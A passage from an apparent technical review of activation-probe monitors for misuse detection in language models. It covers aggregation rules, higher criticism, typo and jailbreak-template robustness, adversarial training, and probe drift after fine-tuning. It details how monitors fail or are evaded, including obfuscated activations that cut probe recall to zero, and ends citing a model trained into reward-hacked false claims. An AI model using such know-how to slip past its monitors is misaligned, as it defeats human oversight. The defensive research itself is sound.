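The maximum fails over a fairly narrow range of scores. With five peaks in 1,000 tokens, it catches 99.9% of texts when the peaks are raised by 5, 92% at 4, 43% at 3 and 7% at 2. A developer therefore needs to know how far tokens score above the threshold as well as how many do. If every score fell by the same small amount, twenty tokens just above the threshold could all drop below it, while a single token with a much higher score would stay above it.

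### How many peaks a top-8 mean needs

To compare the maximum with a mean of the eight highest scores, suppose a text has five tokens that score exactly 6 and that all the others score 2. (In the random model, the eighth-highest score in a harmless text of 1,000 tokens is about 2.4, so 2 is slightly low.) Here "lost" means that a peak falls to 2:

| Rule | All five peaks at 6 | Four peaks lost | All five halved to 3 |
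|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean of the eight highest scores | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mean of all 1,000 scores | 2.020 | 2.004 | 2.005 |

The mean of the top eight token scores falls by 0.5 for each peak lost. The alarm fails after two peaks are lost if the threshold is 3.75, and after four if it is 2.75.

However, a top-8 mean can use a lower threshold than a maximum, because a harmless text rarely has eight tokens with very high scores. In the random model with 1,000 tokens, a rough calculation puts its threshold at about 3.1, compared with 4.26 for the maximum. The top-8 mean would then catch roughly half of the texts that have lost four of their five peaks, compared with 96% for the maximum, and roughly half of those with all five peaks halved, compared with 43%. So the top-8 mean is much worse when most peaks are lost and perhaps slightly better when all of them are lowered.

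The rule that He and colleagues use in training behaves differently, because one peak can raise all eight of the overlapping windows that the rule averages. If five peaks of 6 lie far apart and every other token scores 0, the top-8 mean is 6/16 = 0.375, and it stays there when four peaks disappear. If the five peaks are adjacent, twelve windows contain all of them, so the top-8 mean is 30/16 = 1.875, and losing four peaks cuts it to 0.375. The effect of losing peaks therefore depends on how many high scores fall within one short passage.

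Some monitors raise an alarm only after several consecutive high scores. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests alarms that go off after 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, with false alarms limited to 5%. Longer runs allow a lower threshold, because isolated flags on healthy text don't set off the alarm. The lower threshold flags more tokens, but the first alarm doesn't come earlier, because it can't go off until the run is complete.

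In the random model, requiring even two adjacent tokens to score above the threshold lets the threshold fall from 4.26 to about 2.73, for 1,000 tokens and an FPR of 1%. If five adjacent peaks fall from 6 to 3, this two-token rule still catches about 75% of texts, compared with 43% for the maximum. But if four of the five peaks disappear, it catches under 2%. It would also miss about 96% of texts with five scattered peaks that still score 6, because hardly any of those peaks would have a high-scoring neighbour.

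### Rare and weak signals

Statisticians have studied the same problem in genetics and astronomy, where a few faint signals may be hidden among thousands of measurements. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out much of the theory in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), which describes how rare and weak signals can be before no rule can detect them.

Let n^(1−β) of the n tokens be raised, each by √(2r ln n). A larger β makes the raised tokens rarer, and a larger r makes them higher. Since √(2 ln n) is roughly the highest score in a harmless text, r = 1 puts the raised tokens level with that score and r = 1/4 puts them at half of it. The detection boundary is:

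r = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

As n grows, the best rule's error rates approach zero if r is above this boundary, and no rule beats guessing if r is below it. For every β in the range, the maximum works only if r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². It is therefore optimal when β is at least 3/4, which means at most about n^(1/4) raised tokens. That is 5.6 tokens out of 1,000, or 32 out of a million. With more raised tokens than that, a better rule can detect some signals that are too weak for the maximum.

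The better rule counts moderately high scores. Li and Fithian explain why by comparing how many tokens exceed a cut-off of √(2δ ln n). Ignoring factors that grow slowly:

- Harmless tokens above the cut-off number about n^(1−δ), with random variation of about n^((1−δ)/2).
- Raised tokens above it number about n^(1−β−(√δ−√r)²), if the cut-off is at or above their average score.

Counting the scores above a cut-off reveals the signal if the raised tokens add more to the count than random variation does. Comparing the two exponents shows that the best cut-off is at √δ = 2√r, twice the height of the raised tokens. If r is greater than 1/4, this cut-off lies above the highest harmless scores. The best available cut-off is then at the top of the harmless range, where counting scores is equivalent to taking the maximum.

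The maximum does badly in a case simulated in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), where about 1,000 of a million scores are raised by 2. At an FPR of 1%, the maximum would catch about 15% of texts with scores like these, the mean about 37%, and a rule that counts scores above 3 about 97%. A harmless text has about 1,350 scores above 3, give or take 37, and the raised tokens add about 157 more. That total would be very unlikely in a harmless text, even though none of the scores is remarkable by itself.

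Counting high scores doesn't help when a 1,000-token text has five peaks, even after the peaks have fallen to 3. An alarm that requires five scores above 3 has an FPR of about 1.2% and catches about a third of these texts, fewer than the maximum does. The theory is also only a rough guide at this length. Its boundary for five tokens is a height of about 1.9, but the maximum catches only about 6% of texts with peaks that low.

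#### Higher criticism

A developer usually won't know in advance which cut-off to use, so higher criticism tests all of them. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young scientist who is delighted that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

To apply it here, convert each token score to a p-value, the chance that a harmless token would score at least that high. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎. The statistic is:

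HC = max over i of √N · (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

For each i, higher criticism takes the share of tokens that score at least as high as the i-th highest token, subtracts the share expected in a harmless text, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. Donoho and Jin usually take the maximum over only the smaller half of the p-values.

Trying many cut-offs makes a harmless text more likely to trigger the alarm by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold is about 10 for the formula above, because one tiny p-value in a harmless text can inflate the result. Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/N, which lowers the threshold to about 4. A single cut-off fixed in advance needs a threshold of only 2.33. In the million-score example, the surplus above 3 averages 4.3 standard deviations, so it would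 usually exceed the threshold of 4, but by a much smaller margin than it exceeds 2.33.

Ignoring the smallest p-values weakens detection when there are only a few peaks. Li and Fithian note that this version can't raise an alarm unless the fifth-highest score is quite high, which makes it almost useless for detecting one or two extreme signals. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) finds a similar loss of power for very sparse signals when the search leaves out the most extreme significance levels. A monitor built this way would resist false alarms from a single odd token but could miss a harmful text with only one telling token.

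#### Peaks of different heights

The case for counting assumes that all the raised tokens have equally high scores, which seems unlikely for a probe. Li and Fithian let these scores vary and found that the maximum score is then optimal for any β above 1/2, provided that very high scores are at least as common as in a normal distribution. The highest few tokens then provide the best evidence, even if many others are slightly raised. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) compares the maximum with a smoothed version that uses every score. In simulations with 50,000 scores, smoothing helped only slightly for one type of signal and made no visible difference for another.

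When token scores are uneven, it also matters more which ones fall, and this can be true even for a rule that adds up every token's score. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested such rules on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text written by a language model. In texts of 400 tokens, at an FPR of 1%, detection fell from 87.8% to 64.7% when a random 5% of tokens changed, but to 30.2% when the 5% with the strongest signals (20 tokens) changed.

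Combining rules is sensible because a developer may not know whether the signal is concentrated or spread out. Li and Fithian tested a hybrid that raises an alarm if either the maximum or the sum of squared scores is too high, with each rule allotted half of the allowed false-alarm rate. The hybrid did well in their simulations whether signals were rare or common. Halving the maximum rule's false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises its threshold for 1,000 tokens from 4.26 to 4.42 and lowers its detection rate with a single remaining peak only from 96% to 94%.

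### Where real token scores differ

Harmless token scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, because of technical terms. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 is a technical term that scores 8. About 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token texts would contain one, so the threshold would have to be above 8 to keep the FPR at 1%. A monitor that uses the maximum score would then catch at most about 11% of texts with five peaks raised by 6, instead of nearly all of them. Li and colleagues can calculate the distribution of scores for unwatermarked text, but the developer of a probe has to estimate the distribution for harmless text from examples, and the threshold depends on its rare high scores.

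Neighbouring scores are also correlated. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations over time in a model's activations to hidden features that persist across tokens. This affects the mean most directly. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and fades steadily with distance, the mean of n scores varies about as much as the mean of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the mean of 1,000 scores varies about as much as the mean of 53 independent scores, and it catches under 2% of texts with five peaks instead of 8%. The value of ρ depends on the measure. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examines 202 conversations turn by turn and finds measures with an average correlation of only 0.057, as well as running totals that change very little between turns.

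*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) found that short-range correlation makes little difference to higher criticism in large samples, while strong correlation makes the data behave like a much smaller number of independent blocks. It also found that the maximum is more robust to dependence. If 1,000 scores moved in perfect blocks of ten, they would act like 100 independent scores, and the threshold for the maximum would fall from 4.26 to 3.72. But five peaks in the same block would also act like a single peak. The maximum would then miss about 1.1% of such texts, compared with one in eight million with independent scores, and if the peaks fell to 3 it would catch only 24%.

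One cause can also lower all the peaks together, and then extra peaks offer little protection. If each of five peaks had an independent 20% chance of disappearing, all five would disappear in about one text in 3,000, but if a single cause removed all five 20% of the time, they would disappear in one text in five. Measuring how changes to a text affect its peaks will show which case is closer to the truth.

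A common cause is easier to correct for if it also affects the harmless tokens. *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Sparse Multiple Testing Procedures under One-Factor Dependence* (2026) points out that when all measurements share a component, the other measurements can help estimate it. For example, if every score in a text fell by 2, the peaks would drop from 6 to 4 and the rest to about −2. Subtracting the text's median score would bring the peaks back to about 6. If only the peaks fell, the median would stay near 0, so subtracting it would not correct the drop.

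A count of high scores can also overstate how hard the monitor is to evade, because later tokens carry information from earlier ones. If one phrase raises the scores of the next fifty tokens, all fifty may fall when the model represents that phrase differently. An alarm based on those fifty scores may therefore be easier to evade than one based on three scores from separate parts of the text.

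## What small changes to a text do, and whether retraining the probe helps

Ordinary typing errors can make an activation monitor miss attacks, even when the language model still understands the misspelt text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far a typo shifts the activations of three models, then tested five kinds of probe on one of them, using texts from 29 datasets. A probe that read only the last token missed many more attacks after about three small edits, while probes that read the whole message were barely affected. Retraining the last-token probe on altered texts repaired most but not all of the damage.

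### How far a typo reaches

The team measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using 100 ordinary prompts per condition. They replaced one letter of a word with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. At the misspelt token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length barely changed. The effect on later tokens fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

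An activation of length R that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), and a linear probe's score can change by at most that distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. A turn of 43 to 56 degrees moves the activation by 73% to 94% of its length. On Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message turned the final activation by only 4.7 degrees, moving it by about 8% of its length.

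Zenity Labs' plain-language account, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, reports that the activations for two unrelated prompts differ by only about 34.6 degrees, less than the rotation caused by a single typo. This comparison probably overstates the effect of typos. The 34.6 degrees seem to be measured at the marker that ends the user's turn, which is the same token in every prompt, whereas a typo changes the token itself, and any change of token would rotate the activation at that position. The fading of a typo's effect is more informative, because it shows how little the typo affects tokens that stay the same.

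The effect of a change at the end of a message cannot fade, because no text follows it. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop turned the last activation by 7.9 degrees, and using a slash instead turned it by 26.4 degrees. Two typos produced about 1.6 to 2 times the shift of one, measured after the second typo.

### What the monitors lose

The team trained its probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious texts from harmless ones. The 168,440 texts came from 29 datasets. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to hijack the model).

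One test made a few small edits to each message, mostly near the end. These included two typos, a misplaced capital letter and changes to the final punctuation, and altered 3.3 characters per message on average. The other test put a typo in every second word, changing about half of the content words.

At an FPR of 1%, the last-token probe caught 97.4% of attacks in clean texts and 85.4% after the light edits. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would hardly notice the change. Resetting the threshold doesn't help, because the 85.4% is already based on a threshold that keeps the FPR at 1% on the edited texts.

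The median malicious text kept its score, but the worst-affected 5% lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network applied to the same last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more complex classifier didn't solve the problem.

These are the changes in TPR, in percentage points, at an FPR of 1%. "New data" means the probe was tested on a dataset entirely held out from training. The figures are averages over the seven held-out datasets that contain both malicious and harmless texts.

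| Probe | Familiar data, light edits | Familiar data, heavy edits | New data, TPR before edits | New data, light edits | New data, heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 | 38.9% | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 | 44.3% | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 | 40.6% | −1.5 | −5.1 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 | 46.3% | +1.4 | −2.5 |
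| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 | 44.3% | −1.0 | −6.2 |

On familiar data, the last-token probe did worse with three edits than with half the words misspelt. This makes sense because the effect of a typo fades quickly and the three edits cluster around the one token that the probe reads. Attention probes and MultiMax probes, which add up several maxima, can use many tokens, and the same edits affect only a few of them.

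With heavy edits, attention and MultiMax held up best, and the difference between them is much smaller than the uncertainty. The mean-pooled neural network did by far the worst, losing 16.8 points. David and colleagues argue that a uniform average can't give less weight to corrupted tokens, whereas attention and maxima can. That's plausible, but the mean of the last 16 tokens is also a uniform average, and it lost only 4.5 points. Because that probe is linear and reads a shorter stretch of text, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the neural network's loss comes from averaging and how much from its response to unfamiliar activations.

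Moving to an unfamiliar dataset hurt every probe far more than any typo did. The last-token probe caught only 38.9% of attacks on unfamiliar data, even in unaltered text. MultiMax also lost its advantage under heavy edits there, dropping 6.2 points compared with 5.3 for the last-token probe. Seven very different datasets are too few to prove that MultiMax is worse, but the robustness it showed on familiar data may not carry over.

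The small average losses on new data are also misleading, because a probe's detection rate can't fall much if it was already near zero. On one held-out dataset, the last-token probe caught only 0.5% of attacks before the edits. On the two where it worked well, it caught 93.5% and 82.4%, and the light edits lowered those rates by 8.1 and 11.2 points, similar to the drops on familiar data.

### The edits were not aimed at peaks

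The light edits went wherever a message had a suitable word or punctuation mark, and the heavy ones on every second word. Neither kind was chosen to lower a monitor's highest scores, so the losses of 3.8 and 3.9 points measure how attention and MultiMax perform on careless typing and are weak evidence of how they would perform against someone trying to evade them.

Even if a typo always removed the peak at the word it changes, scattered edits like these would rarely remove every peak in a text with several. The heavy test is even easier for the monitor because it never misspells two neighbouring words, so if both produce peaks, at least one keeps its spelling.

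The small loss might therefore mean that most malicious texts have several peaks, or that typos seldom remove a peak. Removing every peak would defeat a peak-based monitor in the first case, but even well-placed typos would do little harm in the second. The study reports how the final scores changed, not the individual token scores, so its results can't show which explanation is right. A developer could find out by recording which tokens score above the threshold before and after the edits.

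Some evidence suggests that it matters which words are changed. David and colleagues cite earlier work in which character changes aimed at harmful keywords cut probe accuracy from about 95% to 80% on four open models. Accuracy is a different measure from true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so drops in the two aren't directly comparable.

A text that the monitor misses matters only if it still works as an attack, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare all three models' responses to clean and altered prompts, 594 pairs in total. It judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs. It rated the responses equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs after light edits, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but in only 50% to 76% after heavy ones. Among the 294 malicious pairs, the edits switched the model from complying to refusing in 12 cases and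 from refusing to complying in 15. Heavy typing errors can therefore weaken the model's own safeguards as well as the monitor, although they sometimes make the model refuse instead.

### Training on altered texts

The obvious fix is to train the probe on misspelt texts. David and colleagues kept the last-token design and applied each of four kinds of edit to each training text with a probability of one half, with at least one edit per text. They then tested the new probe on the fixed set of light edits.

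The retrained probe caught 93.8% of attacks in the altered texts, up from 85.4%, and did no worse on clean ones. Retraining recovered about 70% of the loss from typos, leaving 3.7 points. Some of the loss remained even for edits the probe had seen in training. When the only edit was replacing a final full stop with a slash, the probe again caught 93.8%.

Retraining a probe can only recover a distinction that the altered activations still contain. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this for the distinction between true and false statements, using ten models from four families. They altered statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation, then trained new probes on some of the altered statements and tested them on others altered the same way. A mismatch between training and test texts therefore can't explain poor results.

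The probes still got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text. On simple true or false statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and declined steadily. It fell fastest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, and hardly at all for a small Gemma model. Translation into French or Spanish lowered performance more than one would expect from how unusual the sentences were for the model.

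This probably overstates the problem for a misuse monitor. A typo in a name can obscure whether a statement is true, but the purpose of a harmful request usually shows in more than one word. The 70% recovery in the typing study suggests that most information about intent survives. Haller and colleagues also read only the final token of each statement, so other tokens may have kept information that their probes couldn't use.

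### Reading the probe after an added suffix

The repair that worked best changes where the probe reads and keeps the training texts the same. The system adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, with an instruction to reflect on the message and answer carefully. The probe reads the activation at the end of the suffix. The system then restores the model's stored state to what it was before the suffix, so the suffix doesn't affect the reply.

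The effect of a typo has 30 tokens to fade by the end of the suffix. Putting the suffix in a separate block of the conversation, instead of inside the user's message, roughly halved the remaining shift. David and colleagues trained a last-token probe at this new position, and it caught 99.3% of attacks in clean texts and 98.7% after the light edits. This loss of 0.6 points is about a sixth of the loss that remained after training on altered texts.

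The suffix adds under 4 milliseconds when the model handles one request at a time. When the model handles 32 requests at once, the suffix adds 71 to 135 milliseconds, which is about a third more computing time for short messages but only 3% more for long ones.

The advantage is smaller on unfamiliar data. On the seven held-out datasets, the suffix raised the TPR on clean texts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but it didn't make the probe less sensitive to typos. The light edits lowered the TPR by 4.5 points with the suffix and by 3.5 points without it. The probe with the suffix was still better after the edits, at about 43% against 35%.

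A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), tested several versions of the suffix on three models, always scoring datasets that the probe hadn't seen in training. Asking the model just to read carefully changed the last-token probe's AUROC by between −0.4 and +0.8 points. Asking it to classify the message as malicious or benign added 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, where AUROC was already close to its maximum. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking for any classification.

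Adding a suffix also helped probes that read many tokens. Averaged over five suffixes, the gain was 0.8 to 2.3 points for attention probes and 0.4 to 4.5 for MultiMax probes, depending on the model. Since later text can't change earlier activations, these gains must come from the added tokens. A suffix therefore can't restore a peak that an edit has flattened, but it can add another. David and Fomin didn't test typos, so it is unknown how well the added peak would survive them.

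### Requests inside a longer prompt

Text around a harmful request can cause a last-token probe to misclassify it, much as a typo near the end does. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models, then tested them on harmful requests placed inside published jailbreak templates. The probes detected about 95% of the plain requests, but only 72%, 87% and 64% of the same requests inside the templates, depending on the model. Making the probes 16 times wider improved results slightly on two models and worsened them on the third.

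Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the same probe scored part of that request as harmful. The probe still missed these prompts because it classified each one by its last token.

In Doda's test, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words. The probe had been trained only on last tokens, which also put the maximum at a disadvantage in the study by Sadeghi and Becker. Doda's result is therefore a good reason not to add a maximum to a finished last-token probe, but it is weak evidence about monitors that use a maximum in training.

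Doda also tried a method that follows how the activations develop over the user's message. It fits one statistical model to harmful messages and another to harmless ones, then measures which explains a new message better. This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks. It flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23% to 36%. It learned only from plain prompts, so it needed no examples of the templates. However, it averages the evidence over the whole message, so it would probably be weak at detecting a short harmful request in a very long text.

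In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) proposed reading the first few tokens of the response instead. But in November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported.

### When only the rounding changes

Activations can shift even when the text stays the same, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether these differences matter for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using three number formats and batches of 4, 8 or 16 requests.

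In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the group size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length, whereas a typo moved the activation at its own token by 73% to 94%. When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts differed between two runs. In the more precise 32-bit format, changing the group size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

Small differences matter more once the model starts writing, because they can tip the choice between two nearly equally likely words. In bfloat16, changing the group size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed in 25% of them. Khatri found that 0.12% to 0.15% of the probes' verdicts changed where the compared tokens still matched, compared with 12.9% of verdicts at the twentieth token where the tokens had diverged. Nearly all the changed verdicts therefore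 came from the model writing different text.

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of these changes. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because roughly as many verdicts became correct as became wrong. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts text by text, which would also suit tests with typos.

The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, and each used a single position. Safety monitors work at low false-positive rates and on harder texts, where more scores may be close to the threshold. Some changed verdicts would also be correct in a misuse monitor, since one version of a response may contain harmful details that another leaves out. Still, rounding errors seem far too small to remove a clear peak in the scores of a fixed text.

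### Training against the worst allowed change

Random misspellings teach a probe to cope with typical errors. Someone who wants to evade it will look for the version of a text on which it does worst, and that version may be very rare in random training data. Adversarial training therefore searches for the worst version of each training text and adjusts the probe to handle it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation, which for a probe looks like this:

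minimise over w and b: the average over training texts x of [ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(x′) ]

Here S(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, and ℓ(x′) is the probe's loss on one such version, x′. The inner step finds the allowed version with the highest loss. The outer step changes the weights w and the constant b to lower that loss, and training alternates between the two. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* stresses that the developer must first state exactly which attacks the classifier should resist.

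Suppose that a text has ten allowed versions, and that one probe has a loss of 0.1 on nine of them and 3 on the tenth, for an average of 0.39. Another probe has a loss of 0.4 on the same nine versions and 0.5 on the tenth, for an average of 0.41. Training on random edits would select the first probe because its average loss is slightly lower, while adversarial training would select the second because its worst loss is 0.5 rather than 3.

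One common choice of S lets every activation move by any distance up to ε. For a linear probe whose weight vector w has length ‖w‖, each token score can then fall by at most ε‖w‖, and so can the maximum. With ‖w‖ = 2 and ε = 1.5, a peak of 6 can fall to 3. Extra peaks don't prevent this, because they can all fall together, as the five halved peaks did in the previous section.

The highest score in a harmless text can rise by the same amount, so the probe has to keep the highest scores of harmful and harmless texts more than 2ε‖w‖ apart, which is 6 in this example. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because it increases ε‖w‖ in the same proportion as the gap. Training has to find a direction in which the two kinds of text lie further apart, and such a direction may not exist.

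The typing study shows how hard it is to choose ε. To allow for a typo at its own token, ε would have to be 73% to 94% of the activation's length. The 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts correspond to only about 59%, so an ε that large would probably also cover activations from texts with completely different meanings. About 8% is enough when the typo is ten tokens away, but an ε that small would not cover the change at the typo itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the choice of distance and radius is itself a modelling assumption.

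The developer could instead define S as a list of text edits, such as typos and changes of punctuation. This matches real messages better, but the search for the worst version takes a lot of compute because the language model has to process each altered text to produce new activations. It also protects only against the edits on the list, so a probe that handles every misspelling of a request may still fail when someone rephrases it in perfect English.

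Protection against one kind of change can weaken protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting and found similar trade-offs in image classifiers. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds of change at once, it reached only 50% accuracy under attack. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one kind of image distortion sometimes made a classifier worse at handling others, and recommended testing defences on several kinds and sizes of change.

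Both studies concern images, so the trade-offs may differ in size for activation probes. Still, the studies mean that a good result on typos is no evidence that a probe will withstand paraphrases, translations or deliberate attacks. A developer should leave some kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing.

Researchers call activations "obfuscated" when they look harmless to a monitor even though the model is behaving harmfully. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that deliberate attacks can cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0%, although some types of probe resist these attacks better than others. The paper's 2024 version reports that attacks still succeeded after more than 70 rounds of retraining the monitor.

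Retraining the probe is worthwhile against careless typing, because typos don't adapt to the new probe. Against an attacker who does adapt, each round of retraining removes only the weaknesses found so far. A developer who expects such attackers has more reason to add a detector that doesn't depend on the same activations than to keep retraining the same probe.

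## Whether training makes the telling activations fade

Training rarely removes the information a probe needs from a model's activations, but it often shifts that information enough that an unchanged probe misreads it. Even ordinary training, which doesn't use the monitor, can push activations past the monitor's threshold by accident. Training that uses the monitor's score rewards the model for lowering that score. A model can also learn behavior that lowers its scores only in certain situations, which routine tests may miss. Few studies of these effects examined peak scores, so most of the evidence about peak-based monitors is indirect.

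### Training that ignores the monitor

The most encouraging result comes from He and colleagues, who tested whether fine-tuning would break their probes for biological weapons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmful and harmless requests in encoded text that it couldn't read. The probes' AUROC was between 57% and 67%, not far above guessing. The team then fine-tuned copies of the model to read five different encodings and ran the same probes on them without any retraining. AUROC rose to between 96% and 99%. (The paper's text credits the top-K probe with up to 98.85%, but its detailed results give that figure to SWiM and 98.94% to the top-K probe.)

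The probes gave low scores before fine-tuning because the model hadn't understood the requests, so its activations held little sign of harm. Once the model could read the requests, the old probes recognised the harmful meaning in its activations. This matters for companies that let customers fine-tune a model, since a company may not have the customer's data to retrain the probe.

The choice of aggregation rule made little difference. Averaged over the five encodings, AUROC was 98.3% for the top-K probe, 98.1% for the softmax and attention probes, and 97.6% for SWiM. All four can give extra weight to high scores, and the test included neither a plain mean nor a bare maximum. The top-K probe did better on plain text, where its AUROC was 99.90%. Its chance of ranking a harmless text above a harmful one rose from about 1 in 1,000 on plain text to 17 in 1,000 on encoded text.

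#### Ordinary updates often make a probe stale

A broader test had less comforting results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models in twelve ways and reran the probes without retraining them. Some updates quantised the models, storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned them on general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information.

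Quantisation lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, where a case is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training run. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it left the probe's AUROC below 0.70.

The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for. These figures cover all the updates, including quantisation:

| Monitor | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in TPR at an FPR of 1% |
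|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests a model should refuse (XSTest) | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

As with typos, AUROC alone hid much of the damage. The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 in AUROC but nearly 12 points in TPR.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the probes regained a median of 98% of the performance the frozen ones had lost, so the information was still in the activations. Another repair needs no labelled texts. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map that turns the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, although the standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain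 half its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. For harmful requests, the repair brought AUROC to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

These probes read only the final token of the prompt, so the study doesn't measure peaks across tokens. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt. The check covers only twelve cases, but the larger drop is a concern for monitors that score a response as the model writes it.

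#### Why a rotated direction can still work

Tsatsos found almost no loss in a similar test. Each of four base models had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. When Tsatsos applied probes trained on the base models to the successors, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection of prompts.

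However, the direction in the activations that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If that direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe fixed to the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the gap between the two groups' average scores. A turn of 35 degrees leaves 82% of the gap, which is often still enough to tell the groups apart. The reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the gap, slightly more than this formula predicts.

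Part of the disagreement with Duan may come from the task. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, and the monitor that Duan built from XSTest was also the most stable of the four. Tsatsos also averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, which may be steadier than reading a single token. But an average over such a short stretch reveals little about isolated peaks elsewhere in a text.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward, can change the model's activations very little or a great deal. Tsatsos found that activations in public checkpoints trained this way were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). But *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, found that the probe's direction after reinforcement learning had an average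 cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the original, or an angle of about 64 degrees. The activations changed more in deeper layers, with cosine similarity falling from 0.99 at layer 1 to 0.49 at layer 28.

The drift can be worse midway through a model's training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing the rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery needed a more general linear correction. Both studies measured directions or whole activations, not the scores of individual tokens, but they show that a developer has to measure the drift after each training run because the type of training doesn't predict it well.

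#### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

A monitor can fail even if its probe still ranks texts correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov show this in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) with a small language model that answers logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for claiming that it does, even without a valid proof, and under some settings the model learned to claim this nearly every time.

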